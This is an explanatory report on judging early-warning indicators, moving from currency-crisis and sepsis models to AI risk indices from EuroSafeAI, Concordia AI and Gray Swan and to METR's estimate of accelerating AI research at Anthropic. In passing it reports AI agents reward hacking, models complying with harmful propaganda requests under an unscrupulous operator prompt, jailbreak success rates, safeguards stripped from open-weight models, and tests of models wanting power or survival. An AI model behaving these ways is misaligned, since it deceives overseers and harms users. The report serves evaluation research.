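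loss = θ × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

θ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a decision maker who is more worried about misses. With equal weights (θ = 0.5), the lower threshold has a loss of 0.20 and the higher one 0.455, so the choice reverses. The higher threshold is better only if θ is below about 0.21.

Alessi and Detken also compare each indicator with having no indicator. Never issuing a warning gives a loss of θ, and always issuing one gives a loss of 1 − θ. They calculate an indicator's usefulness by subtracting its loss from the smaller of these two. With equal weights, the lower threshold has a usefulness of 0.30 and the higher one 0.045.

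They thought most central bankers had a θ below 0.5. A central bank can soften a crash after it happens, but the public will blame it if it ends a boom over a false alarm. AI developers may have similar preferences, since a developer bears the losses from a delayed release but may bear only part of the losses from any harm. Choosing θ therefore partly means deciding whose losses to count.

In 2013, Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed taking into account how common the event is. With p for the share of periods that precede an event, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

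loss = μ × p × (1 − h) + (1 − μ) × (1 − p) × f

Here μ weights individual errors instead of error rates. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the lower threshold in the table is better only when more than about 21% of periods precede a crisis. In Kaminsky's sample 29% do, so the lower threshold is better there. If only 1% did, a miss would have to be about 27 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower threshold.

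Applying this formula to Berg and Pattillo's test makes the signals approach look less useful. The 25% cutoff produced 143 errors (91 misses and 52 false alarms), while never issuing a warning would have produced 122. The 25% cutoff is the better of the two if a missed month is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. But if a missed month is more than about three times as bad, a permanent warning in every country would have been better still.

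Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that small changes in Sarlin's preference parameter can alter the result, and that officials would find the method hard to use. For example, if 1% of periods precede an event, θ values from 0.2 to 0.8 correspond to μ values from 0.961 to 0.997, and few officials could state their preferences that precisely. They may find it easier to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and that number determines μ.

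Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue that thresholds chosen to minimise the loss on past data partly fit noise. These thresholds also move as new data arrive, so a warning can start or stop although the risk has not changed. If the indicator produces a probability, the builder can instead set the threshold based only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. For example, if a miss is four times as harmful, the decision maker should act on any probability above 20%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested this method on simulated data and on two published models, one of them for currency crises, and on average it did better on new data than optimised thresholds. However, it requires reliable probabilities, which are hard to get for a harm that has never happened.

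### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic medical records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model combines data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

Researchers outside the company later tested how well the score separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found values from 0.47 to 0.83. One of the best-known evaluations, led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan and published in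 2021, was among several that found the model performed poorly.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Epic reported AUC values of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using data from just after each system started using it. To compare the four systems, they set the threshold in each to give a 60% hit rate.

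| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUC values roughly match Epic's own. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. The second version did better in all four systems.

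The thresholds varied much more than the AUC. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began before patients reached hospital, and worse in the two systems that each consisted of a single large specialist centre. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer there.

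The 60% hit rate leaves out some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed would reduce the hit rate to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The precision figures count each hospital visit once, but staff may see many alerts during one visit. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, there were 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Over a 12-hour period the range was 21 to 35, and over the whole stay it was 4 to 8. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

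The hit rate changes too. At the same thresholds, it was 60% when each visit counted once and between 25% and 44% in the four-hour analysis. The signals approach has a similar gap between hit rates counted by month and by crisis. Anyone comparing two warning systems needs to know whether their hit rates count events or individual readings.

### When a score repeats what clinicians already suspect

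The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so an order can raise the score of a patient the doctor is already treating. If that patient meets the definition of sepsis a few hours later, the high score counts as a correct prediction with an apparently useful lead time, even though it gave the doctor no new information.

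The definition of sepsis makes this more likely. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ failure appeared around the time of a suspected infection, which they identified from orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Antibiotic orders therefore affected both the first version's score and the outcome used to judge it.

As one remedy, Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test). The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, but the first version no longer performed even moderately well.

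Removing antibiotic orders from the inputs may not remove all of the clinicians' influence, because other information can also reach a patient's record when somebody is worried enough to order a test. Inputs to an AI indicator could have the same weakness. A developer may run extra tests on a model its staff already distrust, and experts may raise their forecasts after hearing rumours about the same model. A composite that includes test counts or expert forecasts would rise before an incident without giving the developer any new information.

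Warnings can also change the outcomes. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the second version came into use, so this effect was probably small. But staff could see only the second version's alerts during the study, so any such effect would have favoured that version.

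With currency crises, the bias can be in the opposite direction, because a warning that helps a government prevent a crisis counts as a false alarm. Berg and Pattillo point out that a successful warning system might therefore stop working once it is published.

### Tests for other warning scores

The first test is to hold out later data, which must come from after the score was designed. Kaminsky's 2000 paper reports that the estimated probability of a crisis in Thailand rose to about 100% in 1997. In Berg and Pattillo's version, the estimate stayed below 17% throughout 1996. The difference in dates may explain part of the gap, but Kaminsky had also added inputs such as short-term foreign debt, whose importance had become clear during the Asian crisis.

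Tornell similarly revised the model that had failed for 1997. With coefficients based only on the earlier crisis, the new version predicted the pattern of 1997 well, but Tornell had chosen its form after the 1997 crises. Berg and Pattillo report that other researchers later found that it did poorly on the crises of 1998. The builder of an AI indicator could avoid this problem by publishing the inputs, weights and threshold, and judging the indicator only on models released afterwards.

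A second test is to apply the score in a different setting. A single average would have hidden the differences between the four health systems. But every system had tuned the model to its own patients before the study, so the results do not show how well an untuned version would perform elsewhere. The equivalent test for an AI indicator would be to set the threshold using one developer's models and apply it unchanged to another's.

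A composite should also do better than its best single input. Kaminsky compared them using a score based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. "Base rate only" means forecasting 29% every month.

| Forecast of currency crises, 1970–1995 | Error in quiet times | Error before crises |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.173 | 1.008 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.115 | 0.979 |
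| Number of signals | 0.113 | 0.965 |
| Signals weighted by inverse ratio | 0.110 | 0.862 |

In quiet times, the real exchange rate alone provided nearly all the improvement. An unweighted count of the signals was hardly better than that one input. The weighted composite was clearly better before crises, but its weights came from the same data. For 1996 and 1997, Kaminsky gives errors only for the weighted composite (0.188 in quiet times and 0.879 before crises), so it is unclear whether its advantage over the real exchange rate lasted.

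The last test is lead time. In Kaminsky's data, the average number of signals was only slightly higher in the last six months before a crisis than it had been 18 months earlier. A government can therefore get plenty of notice from the signals, but it can learn little from them about when the crisis will come.

How early a sepsis warning comes depends on what it is measured against. In Oregon, the median correct warning came 10.3 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it. About a quarter of the correct warnings gave clinicians essentially no extra time. At Emory, the median lead over clinicians was 1.4 hours, which may be enough to re-examine a patient. An AI developer that needs weeks to strengthen its safeguards would need a much longer lead, measured against the day its own staff first became concerned.

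## Two risk indices built from benchmarks: EuroSafeAI and Concordia AI

No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so designers of AI risk indices mostly use benchmarks. EuroSafeAI, an AI safety organisation, published its Systemic Risk Index in September 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, has reported on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform since 2025. Both organisations combine test results into scores for a few broad kinds of risk.

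### How EuroSafeAI builds its index

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and assess the risks, but it does not specify which tests to use. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an index built from 1,188 items in 19 existing public benchmarks. The items are sorted into the four risk categories of the EU's Code of Practice for such models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

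The legal categories are broad, while most benchmarks measure one narrow behaviour. Emmerson and colleagues therefore used an MIT catalogue of AI risks to link each benchmark to a particular harm and each harm to a legal category. They kept the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence, and cut items from the largest ones so that no single source would dominate.

The categories still have very different amounts of evidence behind them. The published scores match a plain average of the four categories, with each category a plain average of its tests, which gives the following nominal weights:

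| Risk category | Graded tests | Weight of category | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 25% | 8.3% |
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 25% | 2.3% |

The only test for loss of control uses multiple-choice questions about whether models want power, resources or survival. A quarter of the overall score therefore depends on models' stated preferences, which may predict their behavior poorly. This test has eleven times the weight of DarkBench, which checks whether a chatbot flatters its users or steers them into staying longer.

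Equal weights do not give the categories equal influence either. Across the nine developers on the dashboard, scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk range from 9 to 86, while manipulation scores range only from 27 to 60, so the first category does more to separate the developers. But the four category scores are so closely correlated that any one of them would explain at least 87% of the variance in the overall score (its first-order effect).

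The dashboard also shows three "diagnostic" tests that do not count towards the score. One of them, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about weapons, and correct answers lower the WMDP score because they show hazardous knowledge. Every developer's models score below 10 on it. If WMDP counted equally with the two graded tests in its category, Anthropic's category score would fall from 85.7 to 59.8. Without WMDP, the category mainly measures whether a model refuses to help, and captures very little about how much the model could help if it agreed.

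### Three test stages

Each item goes through three stages. The first gives the model the question as originally published. These baseline results do not count towards the score, because a model may have been trained on a public benchmark and learned the safe answer.

The second stage changes the question in four ways that should preserve the harm. Two reword it, either in the same style or in a more casual or formal one. Another turns a request into a question about how someone would carry it out, and the last asks the model to reconsider the answer it just gave. The third stage embeds the request in a realistic setting, with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), background documents and a reworded question. A separate model, Hermes 4 70B, writes most of the new material. Emmerson and colleagues chose it partly because it rarely refuses.

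A model's score can change considerably between stages. On the original published questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80, so an index builder relying on those questions would have rated the two about equally safe. In the realistic settings, Qwen's score fell to 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 88.

The cause of these differences is less clear. In the one example printed in full, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refuses a request to create an AI system for gender-based propaganda, then agrees to the same request in the realistic setting. However, the generated system prompt tells the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", even though Hermes had instructions to leave out rules of conduct because they would influence the result. The example therefore tests obedience to an unscrupulous operator as well as willingness to produce propaganda.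 The added context could also make some models more cautious by making the harm more obvious, which might explain why both Claude models scored higher in this stage than on the original questions.

### Average and worst-case scores

Dashboard users can choose between two aggregation rules. The average gives half the weight to the four rewritten versions together and half to the realistic setting. The worst-case rule takes the lowest of the five results for each item and averages those minimums. If a model refused four versions of a dangerous request and complied fully with the fifth, the item would score zero under the worst-case rule.

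All 18 models score lower under the worst-case rule, by 14 to 37 points. These seven cover the range:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 | 17.6 |
| GLM 5 | 82.9 | 61.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
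| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

The average and the worst-case rule rank the models in nearly the same order. No model moves more than two places, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.99, so either rule would work for finding which models are safer. But the choice of rule matters for a warning indicator, which compares each score with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 70, the average would trigger a warning for 5 of the 18 models and the worst-case rule for 16.

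Some of the fall is unavoidable, because the lowest of five results can't be higher than their average. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 85 on the rewritten questions and 91 in the realistic settings. If every response either passed or failed, and failures were random, the model would pass all five versions of only about 47% of the items. Its worst-case score of 73 suggests that the failures are concentrated on particular items, which is more useful to know than the size of the fall. Taking the lowest result also means that adding a sixth version would lower most scores even if the models stayed the same, so a threshold set for five versions would then be too strict.

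The worst-case rule seems right for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request and needs only one useful answer. But it also lets a single grading error fail an item. If graders wrongly failed 3% of safe responses at random, about 14% of items with five safe responses would fail, while the average score would fall by only three points. The average is also a better guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter bad behaviour.

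Even the worst-case view averages across categories, so a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. Anthropic has an overall worst-case score of 73.5 but only 59.8 for manipulation, and xAI has 59.6 overall and 41.4 for manipulation. Scores on individual tests within a category differ even more. Google's models score 97 on one of the two graded tests of chemical and biological requests and 25 on the other, which asks for more specific technical help. Their category score is 61, far from both results.

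### Adding capability to the score

A model that agrees to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is good at the task. The dashboard therefore has a slider that combines the safety score s with a capability score c, taken from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability index estimated from many benchmarks:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The score depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1, where the most capable model has the lowest score. For w between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted geometric mean, which suits this scale because high numbers mean safety.

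In a hypothetical example, Model A is fairly safe and capable, with s = 74 and c = 60, while Model B is less safe but also much less capable, with s = 50 and c = 20.

| w | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 54.9 |
| 0.36 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The order reverses where the two scores are equal:

74^(1−w) × 40^w = 50^(1−w) × 80^w

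Taking logarithms gives w = ln(74/50) / (ln(74/50) + ln(80/40)) = 0.392 / 1.085, or about 0.36. Model A ranks as safer if the user sets the slider below that value, and B ranks as safer if it is set above. Test results cannot settle which setting is right, because w is a judgment about how much capability should count against a model that behaves well.

This is a reason for a ranking to show the slider, as EuroSafeAI does. But a warning indicator needs one setting, fixed in advance, because otherwise anyone could make an unwelcome warning disappear by moving the slider. Setting w to zero isn't neutral either, because the score would then stay the same if a new model refused as often as its predecessor but was far better at hacking.

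The capability measure is also general. A model could get better at mathematics and office work without becoming more useful to someone planning a biological attack, and its score would still fall in all four categories. Tests of the relevant dangerous skills would be better, and the dashboard already includes one, WMDP.

### What EuroSafeAI's checks validate

Emmerson and colleagues carried out three checks. The first was on grading. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer key, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, grade the responses independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two models was 0.83 on about 12,000 responses. On a sample of up to 95 responses, kappa was 0.78 or 0.79 between each model and the human raters, and 0.82 between the human raters.

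This is good evidence that the automated grades are about as reliable as human ones overall, but it is weaker for single categories. On manipulation, agreement was 0.79 between the human raters but 0.66 between them and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the sample for loss of control had five responses. The results are grouped by category, not by the developer of the tested model, so they can't show whether Claude and GPT grade models from their own developers more leniently. That would matter because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places.

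The second check was whether the rewritten items still test the same harm. One human rater, who did not know how the rewrites had been produced, compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83% did. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. The rater's figure was 96% for loss of control and 92% for cyber offence, but only 67% for manipulation. The rater judged that half of the reworded manipulation items no longer tested the same harm. Emmerson and colleagues accept that items on some harms, manipulation above all, are hard to rewrite without changing what they test.

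The worst-case rule makes this more serious, because if one of an item's five versions has become a different and harder question, that version may well produce the lowest result. Faulty items could therefore explain part of the low worst-case scores for manipulation, although the audit is too small to show how much.

For the third check, 21 volunteers explored the dashboard and rated 13 statements about it on a scale from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 did so for understanding what it does not represent. Twelve gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score can't show that an organisation is safe. These ratings are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the volunteers read the scores correctly. Still, the score was designed to make its limits visible, and about half the users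 did not agree that they understood them, which is a concern for any official who would act on such a score.

The first two checks examine whether the grades match the responses and whether the items test what their labels suggest. The third concerns communication. None of them compares the scores with harm that occurred later, so none can validate the index as a forecast. A model that scores 20 could contribute to fewer attacks than one that scores 85 if few people with bad intentions use the lower-scoring model or if it is too weak to help them.

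A test of the forecast would need incident records that identify the model involved and an estimate of how many people used each model. Without usage estimates, popular models would look dangerous simply because they appear in more incidents. Emmerson and colleagues have published their code, data and results, so others can save the September 2026 scores and compare them with later incidents.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

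EuroSafeAI's published results are a snapshot of 18 models. Concordia AI's platform is closer to a warning system because it follows risk over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and gave each model a Risk Index in four domains. It tracked the highest index reached so far in each domain, and over one year this rose by:

- 31% in cyber offence
- 38% in biological risk
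- 17% in chemical risk
- 50% in loss of control

A record high can never fall, and it depends on one model at a time, so anyone responding to it needs to know which model set it. Tracking the record is reasonable for misuse, since an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available, but it reveals little about the typical model. In the same year, the GPT and Claude families stayed low in every domain, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell back in three of the four domains. The increase in loss-of-control risk was especially sharp for xAI's Grok models.

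The report also found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had far higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores. Reasoning models made up most of what Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. A dashboard of safety scores alone would not have shown this development.

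In May, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced a later edition of the report, covering the first quarter of 2026. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in the loss-of-control domain stagnated. An average over all the domains could have stayed level and hidden both trends.

In July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, and on August 12 it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The first report had shown a much smaller change, of 17% to 50%. Because the jump came so soon after the new version, some of it may come from changes in the tests or the formula rather than from new models. Running both versions on the same models would show how much. For example, if an older model has an index of 20 under the old version and 40 under the new one, then in a reported rise from 20 to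 80, only the doubling from 40 to 80 is due to the models.

### Splitting a rise between capability and safeguards

When a risk index rises, the right response depends on the cause. If safeguards have become worse, the developer can repair them. If capability has grown, the old safeguards may be working as well as ever and no longer be enough. A simple formula shows how to separate the two. It is an illustration, not Concordia AI's formula:

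R = C × (1 − S)

C is a capability score from 0 to 100, and S is the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards stop. Suppose C rises from 50 to 70 over a year and S rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Then R = C × (1 − S) rises from 50 × 0.40 = 20 to 70 × 0.35 = 24.5, an increase of 4.5.

How much of this is due to capability depends on which input changes first:

| Order of change | Due to capability | Due to safeguards | Total |
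|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first | +8.0 | −3.5 | +4.5 |
| Safeguards first | +7.0 | −2.5 | +4.5 |
| Average of the two | +7.5 | −3.0 | +4.5 |

Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the results from both, as with Shapley effects. On average, capability adds 7.5 points and better safeguards subtract 3.0. For a product of two inputs, multiplying the change in each input by the average value of the other gives the same answer, which is 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 for capability and −0.05 × 60 = −3.0 for safeguards.

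The safeguards improved, but not fast enough to offset the model's greater capability. The rise of 4.5 alone doesn't show that improvement. To keep R at 20 with the more capable model, the safeguards would have had to stop about 71% of dangerous requests instead of 65%. A developer could use 71% as a target.

Large changes are often clearer as factors to multiply than as amounts to add. Here capability multiplied the risk by 1.4 and safeguards multiplied it by 0.875, for a combined factor of 1.225, or a rise of 22.5%. These factors are the same whichever change is counted first. They also show how modest changes can raise an index severalfold. If the safeguards had stopped 95% of requests at first and 85% later, with the same growth in capability, R would have risen from 2.5 to 10.5. Capability would still account for a factor of 1.4, but the safeguards would account for a factor of 3, because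 three times as many requests would get through.

The same method can be used to calculate how much each test contributes to a rise in measured capability. Concordia AI's first report gave the top scores on three tests of hacking ability at the start and end of a year. They rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge, from 55.4 to 91.7 on exploiting software flaws, and from 25 to 40 on a set of hacking competitions. In a plain average of the three, the second test would account for just over half the increase. An analyst might check whether that test had leaked into the training data before concluding that hacking ability had risen so much. The top scores may belong to different models, so the calculation would describe the best available performance rather than the progress of any one model.

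The product formula and EuroSafeAI's formula can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model is very capable and has perfect safeguards (s = 100, c = 95), while another is weak and has poor safeguards (s = 30, c = 20). EuroSafeAI's formula with w = 0.5 gives the first model 22 and the second 49, so the weak model looks much safer. The product gives the first a risk of 0 and the second a risk of 14. The product is more sensible if one can trust the safeguards. If they may fail in ways that no benchmark covers, a risk of zero is far too optimistic, and counting capability separately has some merit.

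The case for not trusting safeguards is clearest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint proposal from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards by further training, and that the developer can't withdraw the model. In the illustration, removing the safeguards would raise R from 24.5 to 70. EuroSafeAI gives the open-weight GPT-oss-120b almost the same average score as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, but the GPT-oss-120b score applies only to unmodified copies.

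Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to set more cautious capability triggers before release. Their "yellow lines" are early-warning indicators that should prompt stronger safety measures, and their "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes. Their method estimates harm from the model's capability, the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it, and how well society can withstand the damage. Benchmarks can cover the model's capability and some of the safeguards. If the number of capable attackers rose or hospital defences got worse, EuroSafeAI's index and any similar index would not change.

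The two indices also share some of their evidence. Both use SOSBench, a set of requests for dangerous scientific help. Both also report results from WMDP, which EuroSafeAI leaves out of its grade and Concordia AI's report treats as a measure of capability. If both indices rated a model as risky, their agreement would therefore be less convincing than agreement between sources that share no evidence.

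### Publishing the measures separately

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes the other route. The company runs 17 benchmarks of its own and publishes 78 model reports, covering four catastrophic risk areas and five general ones. Its front page gives no overall score. Each result stays in its own unit, such as the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, or the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to finish an ordinary task ("reward hacking"). Lower is better for both. These are results for three models released in November 2026:

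| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Reward hacking | Results available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

Averaging the three percentages for each model would hide differences that matter for the response. Gemini 4 Neon's average is 6.6%, but so is that of a hypothetical model with 0.5%, 0.4% and 19%, which would resist requests for weapons very well and cheat in almost a fifth of its tasks. Gemini 4 Neon's problem calls for better filters, while the hypothetical model's calls for changes in training, so whoever had to respond would need the separate percentages.

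The models are also hard to compare because GPT-6.2 Astra has twice as many results as Gemini 4 Neon, as the last column shows. Averaging all available results would compare the models on different tests, while averaging only the tests they share would discard half of GPT-6.2 Astra's results.

Keeping the original units also lets readers work out what a result means in practice, which they couldn't do from a grade of B+ or C. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 for a 95% chance of breaking the first model and about 25 for the second.

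Competition results of this kind could provide an outside check on EuroSafeAI's misuse scores. If people broke the models with low scores most easily, that would support the index with evidence not used to build it, though the evidence would be about safeguards and not directly about harm.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make it harder for developers to train on them, whereas EuroSafeAI publishes everything and relies on rewriting the items. But outsiders can't inspect private items for the sort of faults that EuroSafeAI's audit found.

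The main drawback of separate measures, as with any dashboard, is that no single number triggers a response. An organisation could give each measure its own threshold and respond when any of them is crossed, but the false alarms would add up. With 17 independent measures, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 29% of uneventful periods would have at least one false alarm. That figure would be lower if the measures were correlated. The alarms would also be easier to handle than those from a composite, because a warning about chemical safeguards can go straight to the people who maintain them.

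## A capability index as an alarm for accelerating AI development: Anthropic and METR

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up the development of the next models, dangerous abilities could arrive before the developer has safeguards ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore tracks how fast its models improve on a capability index, a single scale of general ability estimated from many benchmarks. Unlike EuroSafeAI's index, which measures a level of risk, this alarm depends on a slope, the rate at which scores rise over time. A slope is harder to estimate because it changes with the models and dates an analyst chooses to compare.

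### How a capability index combines benchmarks

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes its method, which deals with the problem that benchmarks go out of date. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for every model of 2026, and adding a harder test would lower a plain average of scores.

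The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and links them with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

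The scale has no natural zero or unit, so its makers have to fix two points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models at 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, respectively. Moving from 150 to 160 therefore adds 38 percentage points to the score, while moving from 160 to 170 adds only 10.

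The curve also determines which benchmarks move the index. Suppose a model with an ability of 150 takes three tests whose difficulties and slopes are already known, and the program picks the ability that minimizes the squared errors.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score | Change in result | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.2 | 50% | 5 percentage points higher | +0.80 |
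| B | 150 | 0.1 | 50% | 5 percentage points higher | +0.40 |
| C | 130 | 0.2 | 98% | perfect score | +0.02 |

Nobody chose these weights, and they change as models improve. A model at 170 scores near the maximum on test A, and test B has about three times as much influence as test A, instead of half as much. To find which benchmark drove a rise, an analyst can use ablation, which means refitting the index without one benchmark or a group of similar ones.

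### What a single scale hides

A single number can summarize a model's capabilities because benchmark results are strongly correlated. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too, so one fitted ability value can reproduce most of the scores on both.

The scale loses whatever the benchmarks do not share. Suppose two tests each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on both, while model B scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Both models get an ability of 150, although model B performs like a 160 on the first test and a 140 on the second. If the first test measured skill at AI research, model B would be more worrying, but the index would not show the difference.

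The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. An index with ten programming tests and two tests of other abilities mostly measures programming. This does little harm while all abilities improve together, but if developers concentrate their training on one area, the index may rise quickly or slowly depending on how many of its tests cover that area.

### Anthropic's index and its threshold

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, which it can also apply to unreleased models. Todd (2026) guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI contains more programming, more agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps by itself) and less mathematics than Epoch's index. That selection is closer to an AI developer's work. It is also closer to what developers train their models to do, so the AECI might show a speed-up that a broader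 index would not.

The "dramatic acceleration" threshold is one of those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. The 2025 version defined it in terms of effective training compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company would cross the threshold if effective compute grew as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

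Anthropic has since revised the policy, and people still argue about a doubling, though not always of the same thing. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That compares the present with a hypothetical present without AI use. A rise in the slope of the AECI compares the present with the past. The 2025 definition does too, but it uses an earlier period and a different unit. Because of these differences, a company could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

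### METR's estimate

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. METR's list of what they saw, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, surveys of staff and about 15 interviews.

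METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on everything its staff had seen, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This wider range is an opinion about plausible values and has no stated probability, although some accounts, including the newsletter's own summary, call it a confidence interval. The statistical interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the index, while the wider range also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team did not agree among themselves.

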